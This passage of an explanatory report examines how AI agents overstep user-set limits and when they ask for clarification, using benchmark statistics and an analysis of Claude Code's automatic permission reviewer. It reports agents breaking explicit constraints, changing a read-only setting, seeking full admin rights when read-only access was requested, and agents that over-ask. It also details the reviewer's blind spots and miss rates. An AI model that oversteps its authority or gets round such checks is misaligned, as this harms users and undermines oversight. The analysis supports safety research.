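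Developers complained far more often about agents breaking limits they had stated than about agents misreading underspecified requests. Tang and colleagues attribute 73.68% of the broken constraints to an agent's failure to follow a clear instruction, and these cases make up about 28% of all episodes. They trace 44.10% of the misread intentions to an underspecified request, or about 12% of all episodes. However, some of the constraints concerned working style, such as a request not to keep asking for confirmation, rather than what the agent could touch.

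The comparison is also biased towards stated rules. A developer can easily point to a rule that the agent ignored, but she may never notice that it broke a limit she hadn't written down. If an agent deletes the only copy of some credentials during an otherwise successful clean-up, no complaint will appear in the log until somebody needs them. The labels for causes are rough, since the model that assigned them agreed with human experts 72% of the time.

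In 90.50% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust. Eleven episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, and in most of these the agent had crossed an explicit limit on its authority. Keeping the damage this low depended on people watching the agents, since 91.49% of the problems visibly resolved during a session needed the developer to push back first. Broken constraints were more common among episodes from command-line agents (49.49%), to which developers tend to delegate broader tasks, than among those from agents inside a code editor (32.26%).

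Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell. The share involving overreach on the agent's own initiative also fell, while the share involving broken constraints rose. Agents may therefore have improved more at inferring limits than at obeying them, although they didn't necessarily break constraints more often, since episodes became less frequent overall.

### When one sentence is enough

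A user can find out whether an agent overreached because of a gap in her policy or because it didn't follow the policy by writing the rule explicitly and giving the agent the same cases again. Any overreach that disappears came from a gap. More detail probably won't fix the rest, because the agent is failing to follow a rule it already has.

An instruction works best if it names exactly what the agent may or may not do. Zhang and colleagues compared several additions to the prompt. Without any addition, the models called on average about 1.7 times as many tools as they needed.

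| Added to the prompt | Tools called, relative to those needed | Share of needed tools called |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the user's intent first | 1.74 | 96% |
| Keep to the explicit scope | 1.42 | 89% |
| Minimise data access | 1.18 | 86% |
| Ask for clarification | 1.09 | 74% |
| Exact list of permitted tools | 0.96 | 95% |

Restating the user's intent did not reduce the excess. The other three general instructions reduced it, but the agents also skipped more of the tools they needed. Only the exact list avoided both problems. Like least privilege, it depends on somebody knowing beforehand which tools the task requires.

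A general instruction also relies on the agent to recognise when it applies. Every model in *Task Success Is Not Enough* had an instruction to ask a question if the request was ambiguous. On the ambiguous tasks, the models still made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs, from 20.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 62.2% for DeepSeek V3.2. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since human reviewers agreed that a question was necessary in only 10 of the 13 ambiguous tasks they checked. In a separate test with three models, a policy of confirming actions cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the task completion rate by 13 to 17 percentage points.

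Even a specific prohibition can fail to prevent overreach. SNARE identified 26 scenarios that produced overreach in at least 80% of the product and model combinations tested on them, and seven of those scenarios contained an explicit prohibition. Another six contained an explicit permission, so the count may include changes the user had allowed.

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) go further in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, arguing that better prompting can't resolve the boundary violations they found in routine coding tasks. They think agents misuse the tools they have, so the tools should be changed. When asked to write one missing function, OpenHands with GPT-5 altered the description supplied with it in 59.33% of runs, while Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 did so in 2.17%. Their remedy reduced violations by 52% in one agent product and 32% in another, but it combines new tools with written guidelines,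 so these results don't show how much the guidelines would have achieved alone. Lim and Neo found that one written rule was enough for two of the three models they tested.

A user can't tell in advance whether her model will behave like those two or like Kimi K3. Setting the rule's verdict to "ask" isn't enough either, because most of the overreaching actions in Yan's rules group ran because participants approved them. If breaking a limit would cause serious damage, she needs a protection that the agent has no authority to remove. The read-only setting failed so often because the agents could change it.

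## When an agent should ask

An agent that notices a gap in its policy can ask the user instead of guessing. A good answer tells the agent what she wants, but the question interrupts her, and if she has left her desk, the work may stop until she returns. Whether to ask depends on how likely the agent is to guess wrong and how much harm a wrong guess would do.

### The rule for one question

Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, H the harm if it is, c the cost of interrupting the user, and r the chance that her answer resolves the matter. If the agent asks, the user always pays c, and if her answer doesn't help, the agent has to guess anyway:

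loss from guessing = p × H

loss from asking = c + (1 − r) × p × H

Asking is therefore the better choice if:

p × H × r > c

The table applies the cost model for a whole policy to a single decision. It shows how unsure the agent must be before it should ask, assuming a question takes three minutes of the user's time and her answer resolves 95% of cases.

| Harm from a wrong guess | Ask if the chance of being wrong is above |
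|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Never ask |
| 10 minutes | 32% |
| 60 minutes | 5.3% |
| 200 minutes | 1.6% |
| 600 minutes | 0.5% |

Asking is never worthwhile to prevent a two-minute error, because it would take three minutes and save only 1.9 on average, even if the agent were certain to guess wrong. In the mailbox, the agent should archive a doubtful newsletter without asking, because the user can move it back in seconds. But it should ask before permanently deleting what may be a receipt, even if it is 98% sure that deleting it is right.

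The rule applies only when the user has authorised every option the agent is considering. An agent that finds a colleague's password, for example, can't justify using it by calculating that harm is unlikely.

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, expressed this kind of rule in terms of decision theory in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the program can start an action. His example was LookOut, a program that read the user's email and estimated the chance that she wanted to schedule a meeting. It compared the expected value of doing nothing, asking her and acting. It did nothing when the chance was low, asked when it was intermediate and acted when it was high. The program should ask over a wider range of probabilities when an unwanted action is harder to undo.

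*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, explains why uncertainty about a person's wishes gives a machine a reason to defer to her. In the game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for her but doesn't know the action's value to her, U. If she always makes the right choice, then:

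value of deferring = E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0) = best value without her

Suppose an action has a 70% chance of saving the user 10 minutes and a 30% chance of wasting 20 minutes of her time. Acting without asking saves her one minute on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20). If the agent asks and she always chooses correctly, the action goes ahead only when it helps, which saves seven minutes on average. So asking gains six minutes, or three if the interruption takes three minutes. It gains nothing if the agent already knows whether the action would help. The gain also shrinks if she makes mistakes, and with the three-minute interruption it disappears once she chooses wrongly about 23% of the time.

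### Confidence, answers and fatigue

To apply the rule, an agent has to estimate its own chance of being wrong. That estimate must be calibrated, so that guesses it calls 90% certain are right about 90% of the time. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had models state their confidence at each step of shopping, household and website tasks. GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the benchmark and the prompt.

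Suppose an agent puts its chance of error at 1% when it is really 25%, and an error would waste 200 minutes. The agent will guess, because it expects to lose 2 minutes by guessing and 5.5 by asking, but the true expected loss from guessing is 50 minutes. The agent also needs finer estimates when the stakes are high, because it has to tell a 1% chance of error from a 3% chance. A standing rule to ask before certain actions avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the agent's estimate.

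The user must also know the answer. A user can usually share an error message but can rarely say in what order a program's internal components ran. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied questions about incomplete bug reports. They counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the information and the shortened one did not, and about 37% of GPT-5's questions met that test. If 37% of answers resolve the matter instead of 95%, the threshold for asking about a 200-minute error rises from 1.6% to 4.1%. The true share could be higher, because real users may know things that even the complete report omits.

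Each question may also make the user answer the next one less carefully, if consent fatigue affects clarifying questions as it affects approvals. Suppose one extra question lowers the chance of a useful answer to each of the next ten by one percentage point, and each of those ten concerns an expected loss of 20 minutes. That adds two minutes (10 × 0.01 × 20) to the expected time lost by asking, raising it from three minutes to five. Most experiments on clarifying questions can't measure this effect, because they use a simulated user who doesn't tire.

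### Gaps that appear only during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, April 2026) tests whether agents recognise gaps they can't fill alone. It has 300 tasks, half of them code repairs and half database queries. People planted 1,131 gaps in the tasks, three to five in each. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary fact is missing, such as how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick". Another 36% come from ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for figures on northern California schools that names southern ones.

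The researchers rejected any gap that an agent could fill by guessing or searching. This ruled out gaps whose answer is a common default, such as trying a failed connection three times, because an experienced developer would guess it. An agent can ask a simulated colleague, which gives the missing information if the question targets one of the planted gaps and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

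The benchmark scores questions with a measure called Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved by a question / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent can't get a high Ask-F1 score by asking about everything. If it asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps, its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

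The next table compares each model's success with full information to its success when it had to decide whether to ask. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Task type | Full information | Had to decide | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% |
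| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Code | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Code | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Code | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Code | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% |

Success rates fell from 64–91% to 2–38%. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, because an agent must resolve every gap to solve a task. If Claude Opus 4.6 has a 62% chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently of the others, it resolves all four in about 15% of attempts (0.62⁴). It then has a 38% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts, which matches its actual score on the database tasks. The same calculation gives Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 34%. These two models were therefore much better at noticing gaps than their success rates suggest. Their success rates would fall less on everyday tasks with a single gap.

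The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and usually built on a wrong assumption without noticing the gap. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Claude sometimes recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway, so an agent may notice a gap and still not act on it.

Elfeki and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without any tools to explore the database, and its recall was 11%, compared with 63% when it had them. The drop was smallest for contradictions, which often appear in the task text. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss most gaps in tasks like these. The researchers designed the gaps to emerge during the work, so the difference is probably smaller for ordinary requests.

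### How much newer models have improved

Scores on Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, were much higher in early December 2026. Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.67%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33% and Grok 4.7 with 76.00%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32% and Gemini 4 Argon 62.00%. The margins of error are about four to six points, so the order of the top models is uncertain.

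The leaderboard doesn't label these scores, but they are probably the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex scores 4.33%, which is close to the average of its two original success rates and far below its Ask-F1. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.33%, compared with an average of about 25% in the original study, so some test conditions may have changed. Comparisons within the leaderboard are safer, and the best score there is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6.

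By the same calculation as before, an agent would have to resolve about four in five gaps to score near 80%, assuming it made no other mistakes. That would be a large improvement on the spring 2026 models, but the leaderboard allows three attempts at each task, and a user normally runs a task once. If attempts on the same task are independent, a model that solves 80% of tasks in three attempts could solve anywhere from 41% to 80% in one.

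### Agent products that discourage questions

A model that can ask questions well may still not do so in a particular product. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran the same benchmark in Claude Code, Codex and other products in May 2026. Several of these products have a built-in tool for asking questions, but the agents rarely used it. Some products strongly discourage questions once the agent moves from planning to implementation, which is when many of the gaps appear.

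The researchers then added a second question tool and instructions about when and how to ask. With these changes, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 53% of tasks, up from 7%, and asked an average of 4.7 questions, up from 0.5. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 improved less, from 3% of tasks to 15%.

The most useful wording also differed between agents. Codex responded to a strict order to ask, with a warning that it would fail otherwise, while Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from existing code. These instructions could make an agent interrupt users whose requests are already complete. The experiment doesn't show how often that would happen, because every task in the benchmark has at least three gaps.

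### Telling complete requests from incomplete ones

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on both kinds of request. It paired 500 well-described software problems with shortened versions, written by GPT-4o, that left out details such as error messages. An agent received one version or the other, with an instruction that encouraged questions weakly, moderately or strongly. The table shows how often agents failed to ask about a shortened request and how often they asked about a complete one.

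| Model | Missed, weak | Unnecessary, weak | Missed, strong | Unnecessary, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures with strong encouragement. Llama asked about nearly everything, DeepSeek asked less than before, and Qwen never asked at all. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably do better. The study also counted only questions asked within the first three turns.

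In a separate test, the researchers required the agents to ask. The answers raised every model's success rate, by up to 74% compared with working from the shortened request alone. With the answers, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the complete request, while Llama reached only 54% of its own. Some models used the answers poorly. Qwen sometimes asked which files to change, then searched the code for them even after being told.

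The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code before asking, so they asked only for what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.0 questions, while Qwen asked 6.0 and obtained only slightly more new information.

### Whether agents respond to the cost of asking

Under the asking rule, an agent should ask less when interruptions are more disruptive. Pu and colleagues tested this by describing the simulated user as anything from an always-available supervisor to a busy executive. The models asked fewer questions when interruptions were more disruptive, and they gained more from each question. They presumably dropped the least useful questions first, as they should under the rule.

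It is less clear what the extra questions achieved when asking imposed little burden. Pu and colleagues write that agents then made more progress overall, but they also describe the progress scores as identical for all users. If the scores were identical, the extra questions only took up the user's time.

GPT-5.2 also asked far more often overall than the other models, and gained a lot in total but little per question. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro asked less and gained more per question. Which approach is better depends on the user. If each question takes her 30 seconds, GPT-5.2's may be best, but if each takes ten minutes, she would want only the most valuable questions. A sentence in her policy such as "I'm in meetings all day, so ask only if a mistake would be hard to undo" gives the agent information about both c and H.

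### Separating the decision to ask from the work

Having a separate agent look for gaps can improve asking. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on incomplete software requests. The two-part system solved 69.4% of tasks, while a single agent solved 61.2%, and it asked fewer questions about simple tasks than about complex ones. *CONTRA* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that this approach often misses necessary questions. With a limit of five questions per task, *CONTRA*'s method had a higher F1 score with all four models tested.

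A simpler version uses one model that reports two separate scores. With a single confidence score, an agent can't distinguish a hard task from an unclear request, and only the unclear request calls for a question. Matsnev therefore had agents rate how incomplete the request was, from 0 to 1, before choosing an action, and ask if the score reached 0.5. In household tasks, the F1 score for asking about the right requests was 36% higher than with the better of two single-score methods.

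The extra assessment seems to have taken some attention away from the task, since average success across all benchmarks fell from 27.8% to 27.0%. The scores also weren't usable as probabilities. When Matsnev lowered the threshold from 0.75 to 0.25, GPT-5.1 asked about 62% of the incomplete household requests instead of 4%, and 90% of its questions were still justified. A threshold calculated from harm and the burden of interruption would mean little until somebody had checked what each model's scores correspond to.

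### Training agents to ask better questions

Developers can also train a model to ask, and the reward they choose determines when a question is worth asking. Elfeki and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters, giving it 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and taking away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. Under these rewards, asking raises the model's expected score if the question has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap. The model also received the share of gaps it had found at the end of a task, which lowers the threshold to about 15% for a task with four gaps. After training, the model asked better questions and succeeded more often. Training on database tasks also helped with code repairs, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about noticing gaps.

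These rewards treat all gaps alike, whether a wrong guess would waste two minutes or 200. That works for the benchmark, where every gap blocks the task, but an agent trained this way could ask users about too many small matters.

Another method rewards a question for the information it brings in. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. During training, the researchers know the simulated user's true goal, so they can measure how much more likely the model considers that goal after hearing the answer:

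reward = log p(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log p(goal | conversation)

They average this over the length of the goal's description. Staying silent or asking a question that teaches the model nothing earns no reward, and asking a question that confuses it earns a negative one. The simulated user reveals information only if the question is specific, so the model can't earn rewards by asking "Can you tell me more?"

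A small model of 1.7 billion parameters, trained to ask questions on behalf of other agents, raised average success across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task. A model almost five times as large, without this training, asked 2.6 questions per task, and success fell slightly to 23.0%.

Missing information wasn't the main reason these agents failed, which helps explain why the gain was only 3.7 points. One agent solved 15.4% of tasks without questions, 17.8% with the trained model's questions, and 18.0% when it received the user's full goal at the start, so the questions gave it nearly all the benefit of having that information. When the researchers forced the model to ask more questions, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell. They think unnecessary exchanges distracted the agent.

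Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig built CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks all its questions before a coding agent starts work. Its rewards favour questions that the bug report doesn't already answer, that differ from one another, that the user can answer, and that concern the kinds of information most closely linked to success. The last criterion brings CLARITI closer to the asking rule, because it depends on how much a gap matters. The table shows the results on 250 incomplete bug reports.

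| Who asks | Tasks solved | Questions per task | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Nobody, but the report is complete | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. The two differed by only three solved reports out of 250, so the main result is the reduction in questions. Error messages and other visible failures were the subject of 26% of CLARITI's questions, compared with 10% of GPT-5's, and this kind of information had the strongest link with success.

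When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than when the agent asked nothing. Without the reward for relevant information, success was 32.0%. A question the user can't answer seems to waste her time without helping the agent.

Training can also handle the decision to ask separately from the wording of the question. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained a model called CIGAsk to answer questions about documents, using one reward for the timing of its clarifying questions and another for the information they gained. With both rewards, it asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous financial questions and 26% of clear ones. Without the timing reward, it did so on only 17% of the ambiguous ones. Without the information reward, it still asked often (76%), but its answers after asking were less accurate.

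Even with the full version, most interruptions would be unnecessary. Only about 16% of the financial questions were ambiguous, so out of 100 questions, CIGAsk would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. Any agent whose user usually gives complete instructions has the same problem, because even a low rate of unnecessary questions applies to most of the user's requests.

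### Asking first, asking midway or stating an assumption

Asking at the start is practical because the user is still at her desk, the agent hasn't done any work that a different answer would waste, and she can answer several questions at once. CLARITI's questions at the start recovered three quarters of the success lost through incomplete reports. But an agent can ask at the start only about gaps that are visible in the request. Most of the gaps in Elfeki and colleagues' benchmark weren't visible there, so an agent had to look at the database before it knew what to ask.

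A good compromise is for the agent to read first and ask before changing anything. In the mailbox example, it could search the mail, notice the school bulletin and the old flight confirmation, and then ask about both together. If switching attention takes the user two minutes and each answer takes one, four separate questions take her 12 minutes, while one message with all four takes six. Some gaps appear only after the agent starts making changes, so it also needs to be able to ask midway.

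An agent can also go ahead and tell the user what it assumed, for example that "old" means older than a year. Suppose the note takes her half a minute to read and she notices a wrong assumption 80% of the time. Correcting it then costs 20 minutes, while a mistake she doesn't notice costs 200:

loss from stating an assumption = 0.5 + p × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 200) = 0.5 + 56p

The table compares this with guessing silently and with a three-minute question that resolves 95% of cases.

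| Chance that the guess is wrong | Guess silently | State the assumption | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.4 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| 2% | 4.0 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| 10% | 20.0 minutes | 6.1 minutes | 4.0 minutes |

With these figures, the agent should guess silently if its chance of being wrong is below about 0.35%, state its assumption if the chance is between 0.35% and 5.4%, and ask if it is higher. Being able to state an assumption raises the threshold for asking from 1.6% to 5.4%, which saves the user many questions.

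The saving depends on her reading the notes and being able to undo the work. If she notices only one wrong assumption in five, the threshold for asking falls back to about 1.6%. If the action is irreversible, such as sending an email, a later note can't reduce the harm, so the agent should ask first or leave a draft. When nobody is available to answer, the agent can finish the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer, leave the rest undone, and put the question at the top of its report.

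## Vendor defaults and automatic reviewers

If a user's policy doesn't mention an action and the agent doesn't ask about it, the outcome often depends on a default that the agent's vendor chose. The user may never have seen this default, even though it fills the gap in her policy.

### Default terms in contract law

Courts also have to fill the gaps that parties leave in contracts. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner separate immutable rules, which bind the parties whatever they agree, from default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. A common view was that the law should adopt the default most parties would have chosen, since most of them would then not have to write it down.

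Ayres and Gertner argue that the law should sometimes set a default term that the parties would not want. They call this a penalty default. A party has to speak up to avoid it, which gives the other party or the court information it lacked. Under US sales law, for example, a court will supply a reasonable price if the contract omits one, but it won't supply a quantity. Buyers and sellers don't want a contract for nothing, so they state the quantity, which they can do far more easily than a court could work it out later.

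Their other main example is an English case from 1854, *Hadley v Baxendale*. A carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft to the makers of a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court held that the carrier did not have to pay for lost profits it could not have foreseen. A customer who could lose an unusually large amount therefore has a reason to tell the carrier, which can then take more care or charge more.

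"Deny unless stated" works like a penalty default, because a user who wants the work done has to tell the agent what it may do. "Allow unless forbidden" is closer to what most users would choose for most actions, but it is harder for a user who disagrees, because she must foresee that the agent might try an action before she can forbid it. She also gets less warning of mistakes, since a wrongly blocked action holds up the work, while a wrongly allowed one may leave no sign.

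The better default can therefore be one that most users would change. Suppose 950 of 1,000 users would permit an action and 50 would not, and changing the setting takes five minutes. If the default is "deny", all 950 are blocked and change the setting. If it is "allow", only 5 of the 50 foresee the problem, and the other 45 each suffer one mistake.

| Time lost per mistake | Total under "deny" | Total under "allow" |
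|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 4,750 minutes | 2,725 minutes |
| 600 minutes | 4,750 minutes | 27,025 minutes |

"Deny" is the better default once a mistake loses more than 105 minutes, even though 95% of users would change it. This assumes that users respond to a block by granting a narrow permission. If they instead allow everything, as many Claude Code users have done in response to permission prompts, they lose the protection.

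### How Claude Code's reviewer completes a policy

In Claude Code's auto mode, the automatic reviewer is a second model with a long prompt. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, most of the prompt is a template that is the same for every user. It covers how to work out what an action really does, how to tell what the user has authorised, and in what order to apply the rules. Users can fill in three slots in the template: the environment the reviewer should trust, the actions it should block, and exceptions to those blocks.

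Anthropic fills all three slots in advance. By default, the reviewer trusted only the project the agent was working on. It had more than twenty block rules, which covered destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on untrusted sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The exceptions were narrow, such as installing software packages the project already lists. A user who writes nothing therefore still has a fairly detailed policy written by Anthropic.

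The template treats the agent's own choices as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This principle works as a penalty default for the actions that the block rules cover. By October 2026, the slots had become four lists, according to Anthropic's configuration guide.

| List | Effect | What the user's request can change |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Names the repositories, services and data stores to trust | Nothing directly |
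| Allow | Makes exceptions to the soft blocks | Nothing directly |
| Soft deny | Blocks destructive actions | Permits one if it names the exact action |
| Hard deny | Blocks sending sensitive data outside | Nothing |

A force-push, which overwrites a project's history on a shared server, is on the soft-deny list. Asking the agent to "clean up the repo" does not authorise one, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. The user has to name the action, which shows that she knows what she is asking for. The hard-deny list is like an immutable rule, except that she can edit it in her settings or leave auto mode.

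The vendor can also change the defaults. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quoted a built-in rule from March that blocked pushing code directly to a project's main branch. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, later versions allow this by default. If a user's instructions never mentioned the main branch, the same instructions would have led to a push being blocked in spring and allowed in autumn. The verdict can also depend on her subscription, because terminal sessions now start in auto mode on Pro, Max and Team plans but in Manual on Enterprise plans.

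For other gaps, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's request relies on them. If an action isn't dangerous enough to match a block rule, the agent usually acts on its own guess. The reviewer can stop the agent from deleting a shared database, but it won't detect that the agent has booked the wrong one of two equally good hotels.

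### What the reviewer can see

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the results of those calls, and it removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. Anthropic also tested other arrangements on examples of overreach. Showing the reviewer everything made it less accurate. Showing it only the tool calls gave the lowest miss rate, but the reviewer then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

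This limits the gaps the reviewer can fill. If a user types "cancel my job" and the agent looks up her jobs, the reviewer sees a command with a job name she never mentioned. It can't tell whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up, or whose job it is. But the reviewer and the agent both read the project's instruction file, so a rule written there, such as "never force push", reaches both.

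### Error rates on real actions

The reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same material more carefully. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and misses on 52 real overreach actions.

| | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
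| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed most of the false alarms but also cleared some actions that the first had rightly flagged. With 52 cases, 17% is about nine misses, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a reviewer to notice too.

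In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the dangerous action, such as a force-push or a deletion, but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one example, it treated the user's instruction to "clean up the PR" (pull request) as consent to a force-push. In another, it treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt but found no wording that did more good than harm. The reviewer's errors were therefore mainly about what a coarse instruction covers, which the agent had also misjudged.

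False alarms do less damage, because the agent receives the reason for the block and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program turns to the user. But a low rate still adds up. In a session with 26 reviewed actions, all of them harmless, a false alarm rate of 0.4% gives about a 10% chance of at least one block:

1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%

Anthropic reports that the reviewer blocks an action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode. It calls this evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. Three incidents inside Anthropic are better evidence. In one, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control, and the reviewer caught the mismatch.

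### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared auto mode with manual approval in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. All came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action and on the severity of the harm, where overwriting a scratch file scored 0 and deleting rows from a live database scored 7. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manual approval sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level.

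These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, including 63 that caused serious harm, and the systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic sessions in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally dangerous.

The users also chose their own modes. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so those who follow this advice do their most dangerous work under manual approval. But auto mode lets agents work for longer, which gives each session more chances to go wrong and may hide some of the automatic reviewer's benefit. The grading also counts an action against manual approval if the user never requested it but approved it at a prompt, even if she understood and wanted it.

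The result fits the experiment with paid testers, in which the reviewer blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people refused 13.6%. But it doesn't establish how much harm the reviewer prevents. Anthropic could get a clearer answer by comparing all sessions shortly before and after 14 August, when the default changed for many users regardless of their work.

### Deliberately ambiguous requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned at launch that the reviewer might allow risky actions if the user's intent was ambiguous or the reviewer had too little information about the environment. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases in April.

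They wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how clearly they stated the action, how many items the wording could match, and whether a mistake would affect a test system or a live one. They ranged from naming the exact job to cancel to remarking that the user's old jobs "could use attention". For each request, the researchers decided in advance which items the user had authorised, based on the ticket number, the owner and the system. Other items with very similar names were off limits.

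Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that would change something. Some of them ran without going through the reviewer.

| | All 253 actions | The 160 examined by the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | 142 | 91 |
| Allowed (misses) | 115 (81.0%) | 64 (70.3%) |
| Authorised actions | 111 | 69 |
| Blocked (false alarms) | 22 (19.8%) | 22 (31.9%) |

The reviewer blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions it examined and 32% of the authorised ones. On these requests, the user could infer almost nothing from a block about whether the agent had exceeded its authority. The 32% false alarm rate may be somewhat inflated, because the agent retried some blocked restarts one at a time and each attempt counted.

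Ji and colleagues stress that their miss rates don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The unexamined actions explain only the difference between 81.0% and 70.3%. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, where overreach often looks different from what the user asked for. In Ji and colleagues' cases, the unauthorised action was the same kind of action on a neighbouring item, often distinguished by who owned it. The reviewer doesn't receive tool results, so it may have had no way to check ownership.

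When a mistake would affect a live system, the reviewer became stricter in general. Its miss rate fell from 88.1% to 74.7%, while its false alarm rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%. How clearly the user stated the action made no consistent difference, though the study was too small to rule one out. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with the reviewer and 29.7% without it. The difference is about four tasks out of 128, each attempted once, so it could be due to chance.

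The test used synthetic tasks and one model, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since. Later versions block one of the errors seen in this test, commands on a shared cluster that reach beyond the resource the user named. Nobody has published a repeat of the test with the newer rules.

### The same action with different permission

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) presents AuthorizationPairs, a test that separates judging permission from recognising danger. Each of its 50 scenarios combines one fixed action, such as a 75-dollar refund, with four sets of evidence, two that permit the action and two that don't. For example, an employee may have been authorised to give refunds of up to 100 dollars, or may have had that authority withdrawn. A reviewer that always allows or always blocks is wrong half the time. Three security experts labelled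 all 200 cases and agreed on 186 before discussing the rest.

The researchers ran eight reviewers on 160 of the cases. Claude Code's was not among them.

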